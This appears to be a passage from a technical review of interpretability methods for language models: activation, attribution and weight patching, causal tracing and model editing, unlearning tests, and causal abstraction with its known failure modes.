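Let $a$ be the output of an earlier head and $b$ the output of a later head that depends on it, with $b = ma + c$ when the later head responds normally. Patching the earlier head moves the pair $(a, b)$ along that line. Patching the later head changes $b$ and leaves $a$ at its original value $a_0$. Now consider the product

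$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c).$$

When a patch changes only one of two heads, the product of their changes is zero. Two theories of the circuit that differ by a multiple of this product therefore predict the same result for every single-site patch, but can predict different results when both heads change.

Kadu and colleagues count how many such differences are possible if the output is a cubic polynomial in the patched values. With two sites, the polynomial has 10 coefficients. Single-site patching can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 3, or 30.0%, undetermined. With five sites, it determines 16 of 56 and leaves 71.4% undetermined.

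These percentages apply to idealised connections in which one output is a straight-line function of the other. The researchers prove that no polynomial difference stays hidden for idealised versions of softmax, the function attention heads use to compute their weights. The problem was also milder in real models. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-site patching revealed at least a trace of every difference between cubic theories. But in 171 of those runs, patching both sites made the interaction above more than ten times as visible, in mean square. An interaction that is hard to see may also be too small to matter, so these results do not show that single-site patching gave wrong answers.

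To measure an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues returned to GPT-2's name circuit. Its "S-inhibition" heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, "John" in the example. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when an S-inhibition head has the replacement output $u$ and a name mover has the replacement output $v$, with 0 for an unchanged output. The interaction is

$$T = [Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)] - [Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)],$$

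which is the name mover's effect after the earlier head has changed, minus its effect before. In the median run, $T$ was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Individual combinations could be much further off, and the largest in each run had a median of 17.4%. A repeat on 24 new prompts also met the limits that the researchers had set in advance for the size of the interaction. They still call the result exploratory, because numerical noise prevented a planned comparison with unrelated heads.

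So for this pair of heads, a researcher could reuse the single-site measurement with little error on average. But the test fixes the name mover's output, so it leaves out the S-inhibition head's main function, which is to change that output.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component and prompt, which becomes expensive for large models. *Attribution patching* estimates all the results at once. Let $M(a)$ be the output score as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch would make. If $M$ is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

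$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The left side is the exact effect of the patch. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. A single backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, gives the gradient $\nabla M$ for every component. The formula is gradient times input with one improvement: it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two real runs, so the reference point is another prompt instead of zero.

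Attribution patching gives a good estimate if the output changes at a steady rate as the activation moves from one value to the other. If $M(a) = a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 1, the gradient at the start is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect, although the true effect is 1. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion is 1, which makes up the difference.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the main source of error is the way later parts of the network respond to the patch. Correcting only for the curve of the patched neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse. They instead compute the second term for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. They can also divide the patch into several small steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects,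 as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

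On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, it helped only slightly, and the remaining errors make the estimated effect sizes unreliable. The factual prompts were corrupted with a random token, which may produce larger changes than swapping one name for another.

Such errors can cause an important component to be overlooked. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the second term to the first to flag doubtful estimates. On Pythia-410M, this check caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. A researcher could then run exact patches on the flagged components.

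*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) offers a way to use exact patches with less computation. It found that a few components account for most of attribution patching's error and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. Its method measures those few components exactly and uses their errors to adjust the other estimates.

All these corrections make an attribution more faithful to the network, but they cannot distinguish an origin from a later site. In the chain $u \to v \to z$, attribution patching has no error but still gives $u$ and $v$ the same score.

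### Why a model says a forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) used patching on a real failure. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, to answer questions in one word without using the most natural answer, for example to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris". Across 2,500 questions, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when it was unlikely to give that answer without the instruction, and in 44% when it was very likely to.

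The model paid more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this cannot explain why some attempts failed. The instruction had made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, which makes this a better sign of failure.

Rana then patched 250 cases. For each layer, he took the vector at the final position, where the model produces its answer, from a run without the instruction and copied it into the run with the instruction:

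| Layers (numbered from 0) | Change in the word's probability, failures | Change in the word's probability, successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 either way | Less than 0.01 either way |
| 20–23 | −0.05 to −0.14 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| 24–25 | −0.14 to −0.15 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| 26–27 | −0.11 to −0.14 | +0.24 to +0.38 |

Rana concludes that layers 20 to 27 carry the difference between obeying and disobeying, but this doesn't show that the failure begins there. The result for layer 27 was guaranteed. Only the final conversion to probabilities comes after it, so the patched run must give the same answer as the run without the instruction. The +0.38 is just the average amount by which the instruction had reduced the word's probability in the successful cases.

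Patching the early layers had no effect, but this does not rule them out either. As Rana points out, the patch changes only one position, and later layers can still use the instruction from its earlier positions. Layers 0 to 17 could misprocess the instruction there without affecting this test. The late-layer results show when the instruction's effect reaches the position where the model answers, so they are evidence of how the failure is expressed, not of where it starts.

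The negative numbers for failures mean that the instruction made the forbidden word more likely on average, but they also depend on which cases were patched. Rana selected equal numbers of failures from five levels of baseline probability, whereas 438 of the 624 failures in the full dataset were at the highest level. At that level, the instruction did reduce the word's probability, by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.90 in successes. In the typical failure, therefore, the instruction worked, but too weakly.

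Patching is also easy to get wrong. In the first version of the study, each patch reused stored activations that earlier patches had altered. Rana reran the experiments and added a check that a run with nothing patched reproduces the original output exactly.

To look for an earlier cause, a researcher could compare a prompt with an instruction forbidding "Paris" to one with an instruction forbidding an unrelated word. The positions in the two prompts would then match, so the researcher could patch the activations at the instruction, layer by layer, along with the heads that carry its content to the final position. This might show where the instruction's effect weakens, but not why training left it so weak, because both runs would use the same weights.

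## Does patching find where a behaviour was learned or where it passes through?

Researchers run a base model and a fine-tuned version of it on the same prompt to find out what training changed. They can copy either activations or weights from the fine-tuned version into the base model, and the two kinds of patch can identify different components.

Suppose that in the chain $u \to v \to z$, fine-tuning changed only the equation for $u$, from $u := 0$ to $u := x$, where $x$ is the input. Copying the fine-tuned model's activation at $v$ into the base model fully restores the behaviour, because that activation includes the effect of the change in $u$. Copying the weights at $v$ instead has no effect, since both models have the same weights there. In a real network, $v$ might be an attention head that collects signals from many earlier neurons, or a neuron that amplifies one of them. The behaviour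 can depend on such a component even if fine-tuning never changed its weights.

### Weight patching

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this difference to study how models learn to follow instructions. They copied the weights of a single attention head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, and measured how much closer this brought the base model to following an instruction.

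Whether a reply obeys an instruction depends on many tokens, so they measured an internal signal instead. For each type of instruction, they computed a direction in activation space, the average difference between the tuned model's activations with the instruction in the prompt and without it. They then chose as the anchor layer the one where adding this direction to the base model's activations did most to make that model obey. The score $F(M, x)$ is how closely model $M$'s activation at the anchor layer matches the direction on prompt $x$.

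Let $B$ be the base model, $T$ the tuned model, and $B_c$ the base model with component $c$'s weights taken from $T$. The share of the gap that the component restores is

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(B_c, x) - F(B, x)}{F(T, x) - F(B, x)}\right].$$

If the match is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the tuned model and 0.35 after the transplant, the transplant has restored 0.15 of the 0.6 difference between the models, or 25%. For activation patching, Sun and colleagues used the same formula but copied the component's activation instead of its weights.

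The main experiments used base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. The six tasks were to avoid commas, include a title, divide the reply into sections, put it in quotation marks, highlight some sections, and write in English capitals. They came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The directions were too weak to use on IFEval's other tasks, so the results may not apply to those.

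On the capital-letters task, activation patching tended to rank attention heads in the middle layers highest, while weight patching tended to pick out neurons in the early layers. The researchers then removed or restored whole groups of these components. Removing a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons reduced performance even more, and restoring them recovered much more. A plausible explanation is that the heads pass on a signal that the early neurons create, so the heads are of little use in a base model that lacks the signal.

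To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues traced each of the top 20 heads back to the neurons whose weight changes did most to supply the signal it needed. They compared these suppliers with the neurons that weight patching had found, and averaged the overlap across the six tasks:

| Model | Best-matching head | Average of top 5 heads | Average of top 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 49% | 35% |
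| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54% | 51% | 37% |

These models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two short random lists would barely overlap. But the two lists are not independent, because the tracing method and the approximation that the researchers used to screen neurons for weight patching both multiply each neuron's weight change by a gradient. This may explain some of the agreement.

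The approximation was necessary because testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model, while the approximation took less than half a minute. It found 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model, but only 49% in the 13B model.

### Why the sources are only "candidates"

Sun and colleagues call the early neurons "candidate" sources for several reasons. Weight patching can find only differences between the two models, so it misses anything that both learned in the original training. The tuned model also differs from the base model in many ways besides following the instruction. And the method tests whole heads and neurons, so a component with a high score is not necessarily the final origin of the behaviour.

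Passing both the removal and restoration tests does not prove that a component is a source. Some neurons after the anchor layer also passed both, and the researchers think these turn the signal into the reply. The researchers call the early neurons sources partly because of their position. Training may well have put different parts of the behaviour in each group, in which case the behaviour has no single place of origin.

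Weight patching can also miss a component that training did change. Suppose fine-tuning changed $u := 0$ to $u := x$ and $v := u$ to $v := 2u$ in the chain. With an input of 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. Copying only the new weights at $u$ into the original model restores half of this rise, but copying only those at $v$ restores nothing, because $u$ is still 0. Patching one component at a time therefore favours early changes when later ones depend on them. Sun and colleagues' results may favour early neurons over the heads in a similar way.

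The scores are useful for deciding which parts of two fine-tuned models to keep when merging them. Merging a coding model with an instruction-following model this way produced a model that scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for simple averaging. This suggests that the scores identify weights that matter for following instructions, but it does not show that those weights came first in the causal chain.

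### Can activation patching find components that training changed?

Asiaee proves that if fine-tuning changed only certain components, patching the activations of all of them into the base model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. Every other component then receives the same inputs as in the fine-tuned model and computes the same outputs. The converse is false, as patching $v$ in the chain showed, so a successful patch does not prove that the patched components are the ones training changed.

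To test how often patching finds the heads where a behaviour was learned, Asiaee built small transformers with 16 attention heads and fine-tuned only three heads in each. The task was to identify those three. Each score below is the number of heads in both the chosen and fine-tuned sets, divided by the number in at least one of them. Choosing all three correctly scores 1, and choosing two correct heads and one wrong one scores 0.5.

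| Method | Only three heads changed | Noise added to other heads | Decoys added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, adding the most helpful head each time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Choosing the heads whose activations changed most | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Random choice | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Measuring how much each activation changed was the best method until Asiaee added decoys, which were copies of the fine-tuned heads with their effect on the rest of the network cut to 5%. The decoys' activations changed a lot but had little effect. Patching held up better because it measures effects. But even without decoys, a search through every possible set of three heads scored no higher than 0.90, so the set that restores the most is not always the set that training changed.

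These averages cover only five runs, on networks with four layers. A large model whose weights have all changed has many more places where a component could pass on a change made elsewhere, and there is no known correct answer to check the results against.

### What had the fine-tuned models learned?

Asiaee then fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on three sets of questions. The candidates were its 384 attention heads and 24 blocks of neurons, one block per layer. Asiaee measured how much more probability fine-tuning gave to the reference answers, on a logarithmic scale, and how much of this gain patching could restore:

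| Task | Restored by 5 components | Restored by 16 components | Share of the gain from the end-of-answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| PubMedQA, yes/no/maybe questions on medical research | 103% | 102% | about 62% |

(Values above 100% mean that the patched model scored slightly better than the fine-tuned one.)

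Most of the gain on MMLU and PubMedQA came from the token that ends the answer, which the fine-tuned model had learned to produce after one letter or word. The gain therefore doesn't show that five components hold most of what the model learned about medicine. Its accuracy on MMLU was 23.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On PubMedQA it answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions, probably because about 93% of its training examples had that answer.

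The five components therefore mainly carry a change in formatting and a tendency to answer yes. When Asiaee ranked components by their effect on MMLU accuracy instead, the new ranking was unrelated to the first. On the maths problems, where the answers are long and stopping accounts for little of the gain, the effect was spread over many more components. Someone investigating a misbehaving model could make the same mistake if their score measures the style of the bad answers more than the behaviour itself.

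### A good place to patch may be a poor place to train

If a few components carry a behaviour, training only those components might seem the best way to produce it. Asiaee shows why this does not follow. Let $R$ be a model's average error on the task. Let $\delta$ be the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the fine-tuned model, and $\varepsilon$ the distance between the patched model and the closest model that local training could produce. If a change in the output changes the error by at most $L$ times as much, then that closest model satisfies

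$$R_{\text{local}} \leq R_{\text{fine-tuned}} + L(\delta + \varepsilon).$$

A good patch makes $\delta$ small but gives no information about $\varepsilon$. Patching supplies the right activations from outside, whereas a locally trained model has to compute them with the weights it is allowed to change.

Asiaee tested this with *LoRA*, a method that freezes a model and trains small additions to chosen layers. The additions had exactly the same number of trainable parameters however the layers were chosen. The table gives the average error on test questions (lower is better) over nine sizes of addition and three runs:

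| How the layers were chosen | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked heads in patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| At random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Largest weight change in full fine-tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| All layers, with smaller additions to each | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

Choosing layers by patching gave the worst result on the maths problems. On the other two tasks it had the lowest average error, but its lead over random choice was smaller than the variation between runs. Using only one to three layers, where the choice might matter more, gave no clear advantage either.

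The test could have been fairer to patching. Asiaee chose layers by their attention heads, although blocks of neurons were often the highest-ranked components, and then trained whole layers. Training exactly the components patching found might work better. Still, these results give little reason to expect that training will work best where patching works best.

### Editing facts

Researchers ran into a similar problem earlier when they tried to correct facts inside language models. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. It adds random noise to the words that name a subject, such as "Space Needle", so the model no longer recalls the right city. It then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues used the results to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method that makes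 a small change to one layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could already recall. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

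One reason is that editing worked almost everywhere. ROME achieved more than 96% of the largest possible change at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Forcing the right answer is the task most similar to tracing, but even there the tracing result explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success. They concluded that tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene to change the answer.

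### How can an edit work in the wrong place?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers an explanation. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but no later component uses it. The second can change the model's answer, but it is 0 for both landmarks. Copying the whole activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt to the Colosseum prompt changes $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, which has no effect on the answer.

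Copying only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The second number is no longer zero, so the answer can change. The patch uses a difference that the model ignores to switch on a normally inactive pathway. Makelov and colleagues show that patches along a single direction correspond approximately to the kind of weight edit that ROME makes. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact.

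Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same weakness in experiments on truthfulness. Earlier work had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as important for truthful answers, and simple edits worked better on those heads than on randomly chosen ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of those single-head edits matched fine-tuning across the whole model. If edits in many separate places can produce the same change, success in one of them is weak evidence that the behaviour is stored there.

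### Later work on choosing a layer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is with methods that judge components only by their effect on the output. Such methods tend to select the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, and miss the earlier layers that look the fact up. The researchers located the lookup layers separately, for example by finding where a simple classifier could first read an athlete's sport from the activations. They then fine-tuned either these layers or the components identified by causal tracing to change which sport the model associated with selected athletes.

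To test whether the original facts were still in the model, the researchers retrained it on the true sports of half of these athletes and asked about the other half. Models edited at the layers identified by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Edits at the lookup layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. But the advantage was small when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in a given sport, and the retraining test was informative on only one of their tasks.

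More recent results on causal tracing are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing results matched the layers where editing worked best closely in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33).

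Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best layer to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. Editing every fact at one well-chosen layer usually worked nearly as well as finding the best layer for each. Their gradient-based method of choosing that layer beat causal tracing in most comparisons, though often by a small margin. Causal tracing still did better than choosing at random, and they say it remains a widely used standard.

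### Deleting information from a known location

In these studies, nobody knew for certain where the model had stored a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using an attribution method to supply the right answer would be circular, because the test would only measure agreement with that method. They instead chose the location before the model learned the information.

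The researchers continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any of them. They then used existing "unlearning" methods to try to remove the details of some groups while keeping those of the others.

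The methods appeared to work when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the deleted details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the details' true location in the weights, it removed them much more thoroughly. Location therefore seems to matter for removing information, although Hase and colleagues found that it hardly matters for overwriting an answer. A model that stops misbehaving after an edit may likewise still contain whatever produced the misbehaviour.

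The planted details are an unusual case because the researchers scattered them at random over individual weights. Ordinary training may store information in a more organised way, and a method that searches for whole neurons or layers could not exactly match a random scatter of weights. The test is therefore better evidence that current methods miss a known location than of how badly they would miss one produced by ordinary training.

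## Can causal abstraction identify the real cause?

Patching and weight editing give results in terms of layers, attention heads and neurons. To call one of these a root cause, an investigator needs an ordered list of meaningful variables. Activations are ordered, since each layer depends on earlier ones, but a layer has thousands of them and none has a name. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that knowing all of a network's weights and equations does not make it understandable. We still lack a simpler description of the same process that a person can follow.

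A *causal abstraction* is a tested claim that a network's internals behave like the variables of a simpler causal model. The investigator proposes the simpler, *high-level* model, then chooses an *alignment*, which assigns some of the network's activations to each high-level variable and ignores the rest. Let $L_i$ be the network after an intervention $i$, and $H$ the high-level model. Let $\tau$ translate the network's state into values of the high-level variables, and $\omega$ translate interventions. The abstraction is exact if

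$$\tau\bigl(\text{Run}(L_i)\bigr) = \text{Run}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a high-level counterpart. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the translated intervention in the high-level model.

### Testing a sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* using a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. They hypothesize that the network first computes $S := a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$, and that some location in the network holds $S$.

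1. Run the network on a *base* input, 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a *source* input, 4, 5, 6, and save the activation at the location.
3. Run the base input again with the saved activation in place.

The source's $a + b$ is 9 and the base's $c$ is 3, so the high-level model predicts 12. This kind of swap, called an *interchange intervention*, is an activation patch for which the high-level model predicts an exact output. It therefore tests what information the location holds and how the network uses it, whereas an attribution would give the location a single score.

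One pair of inputs is not enough, however. Here each source digit is 3 larger than the base digit, so the output would also be 12 if the location held $b + c$. A different source separates the two hypotheses:

| What the location holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 2, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 7 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 10 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 15 |
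| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 16 |

A proof would require testing every pair of inputs, which is a million pairs for three digits, so researchers usually test a sample. They report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

This accuracy depends on which pairs are in the sample. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 9 both have $a + b = 3$, so the predicted output after a swap is still 6, and swapping an irrelevant location also gives 6. *PLOT* (2026) warns that a method that has found nothing can therefore score well on a test set with many such pairs, and scores these pairs separately from those in which the variable changes.

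In their first real application, Geiger and colleagues studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT judged 88% of the pairs correctly, and its internals partly matched a tree-shaped model of the logic. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

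In a trained network, a variable rarely has its own neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that compares two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. Researchers could not align the obvious algorithm with sets of the network's neurons, but they could after rotating the coordinates of a layer. An *alignment map* is a function that re-describes activations in new coordinates before a swap. The standard search method, *distributed alignment search*, keeps the network fixed and trains a rotation until swaps in the new coordinates give the outputs the high-level model predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used causal abstraction to study how Llama reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle, and concluded that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition.

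### Two locations, one variable

Suppose layer 3 of the adding network computes $a + b$, and layer 5 holds a copy that the later layers use. Swapping the value at either layer gives 12, so both layers have perfect accuracy, and accuracy alone does not show which one computes the sum and which one holds the copy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between two given causal models is generally not unique.

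The investigator can find the order as in the chain $u \to v \to z$, by swapping at layer 3 while holding layer 5 at its base value. The output then stays at 6.

The difference matters when the network makes a mistake. Suppose it outputs 7 for the input 1, 2, 3 but correctly outputs 6 for 0, 3, 3, where $a + b$ is also 3. The investigator replaces the layer 5 activation in the first run with the one from the second, and the answer becomes 6. The final addition therefore works, and the sum that reached it was wrong. Layer 3 may have added wrongly, or it may have added correctly and the 2 in the input may have disturbed the copying of the sum to layer 5. The same swap at layer 3 repairs the answer in the first case and leaves it at 7 in the second. A high-level model with only one variable for the sum cannot represent a copying fault; it needs two, $S_1 := a + b$ and $S_2 := S_1$.

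The investigator also has to decide what counts as an error. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. We could say that the network makes a mistake on that input, or we could write a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception and matches the network perfectly. The complicated algorithm has higher interchange intervention accuracy, although the simple one may explain and predict more. Similarly, we could describe a misaligned model as following a harmless procedure that sometimes fails, or as correctly following a harmful one.

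### When the alignment map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
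- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's order of computation.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose a layer only stores $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the network never computes $a + b$ on its own. The activation identifies all three digits, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate $a + b$ itself and treat the result as a coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates stand for a sum of 9 and a third digit of 3. The map back to activations can then produce an activation that makes the network output 12, since the third assumption guarantees that one exists. Another map could do the same for $b + c$, so perfect accuracy would not show which algorithm the network uses.

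Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on small, randomly initialised networks, using the task with two pairs of objects. The maps reached more than 80% accuracy, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. They then tried the name-completion task ("Mary and John went to the store...") on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models cannot do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

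The results on the trained small network are just as troubling for anyone trying to locate a cause. When the maps were linear, accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, so the method gave some information about where the variables were. Non-linear maps removed this information because they reached close to perfect accuracy at every layer.

One algorithm, which copies the first object before comparing anything, stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not powerful enough for this algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it with limited data.

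### Do linear maps solve the problem?

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does. Some evidence supports this restriction. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the name task around training step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance much more closely than that of an eight-layer non-linear map, which was near-perfect throughout training. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify treating this result as support for linear maps. A linear search may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly.

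Linear maps can also create a variable that isn't in the model. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the man is", "the woman are"). Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but one direction in its activations separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another changes the number of the verb. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping the subject's gender also pushes the verb towards singular or plural. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

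Makelov and colleagues' earlier illusion also combined two directions, but one was normally inactive. Here the model may use both directions for other purposes. The researchers found the parasite with a rotation followed by a linear adjustment to just two coordinates, and it worked on sentences kept out of training. Rotation alone worked much less well, but the researchers prove that it can also produce parasites, under stricter conditions.

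Their second example is a variable a researcher might really propose. In two-digit addition, a model could store whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the carry from the second into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of map. But when they removed the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The researchers acknowledge that other components may have compensated, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not need the variable.

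They also suggest a way to recognise a parasite. They moved activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the output at each. For subject-verb agreement, activations from singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those from plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry, activations from prompts with and without a carry were separate, but both lay in a region where the answer did not change. To change the answer, the swap had to push them out of that region, in a direction perpendicular to the one that separated them. This check does not involve removing anything, so compensation cannot affect it, though the researchers do not claim that every parasite will have such clear geometry.

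### New inputs and rival models

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. In the 2025 study, Sutter and colleagues found such a failure on the name task when the training and test sentences had no names in common. But the gender parasite passed a test on new sentences, so new inputs from the same template are a weak check. Even perfect accuracy on every input shows only that the map works for activations that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) makes this restriction precise.

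An average can also hide which inputs an abstraction works for. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) swap activations between many pairs of inputs in both directions, then look for large groups of inputs within which nearly every swap gives the predicted result. In one test, Gemma-2-2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs gave the predicted result. The hypothesis worked well for questions about the first three statements or the last, but poorly for questions about those in the middle. A classifier trained on the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which the hypothesis was 98% accurate.

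High accuracy within a group can be misleading, though. Li and colleagues also examined a supposed representation of the language spoken in a city. Its accuracy was only 14.3% overall but about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping between two Spanish-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, so a location in the model with no effect would also pass this test. Only swaps between cities with different languages could reveal an effect, and most of those failed.

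The same method can help to choose between rival algorithms that always give the same answer. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate a logical formula that can be written in two ways:

$$(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3 \qquad\text{or}\qquad (o_1 \text{ or } o_3) \text{ and } (o_2 \text{ or } o_3).$$

They began with a high-level model that contained only the final answer, and found a location where 78% of swaps worked. The swaps worked mainly on inputs for which "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false, in which case the answer is just $o_3$. This suggested that the location held $o_3$ and that "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was a separate variable, which they then found at another location. Repeating the procedure split that variable into $o_1$ and $o_2$. The network therefore seems to use the first version.

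This reply is the most useful for finding a root cause because it gives the investigator a way to discover variables missing from the first hypothesis. It worked here on a small formula with a known set of candidates. For interpretability in general, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that evidence identifies a class of explanations that fit equally well, and that this class may contain more than one explanation.

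### What would a test on a misaligned model require?

No published study appears to have used interchange interventions to test a high-level causal model of a misaligned behaviour. Applications so far mostly concern arithmetic, logic, grammar and factual recall, where the right variables are fairly easy to guess.

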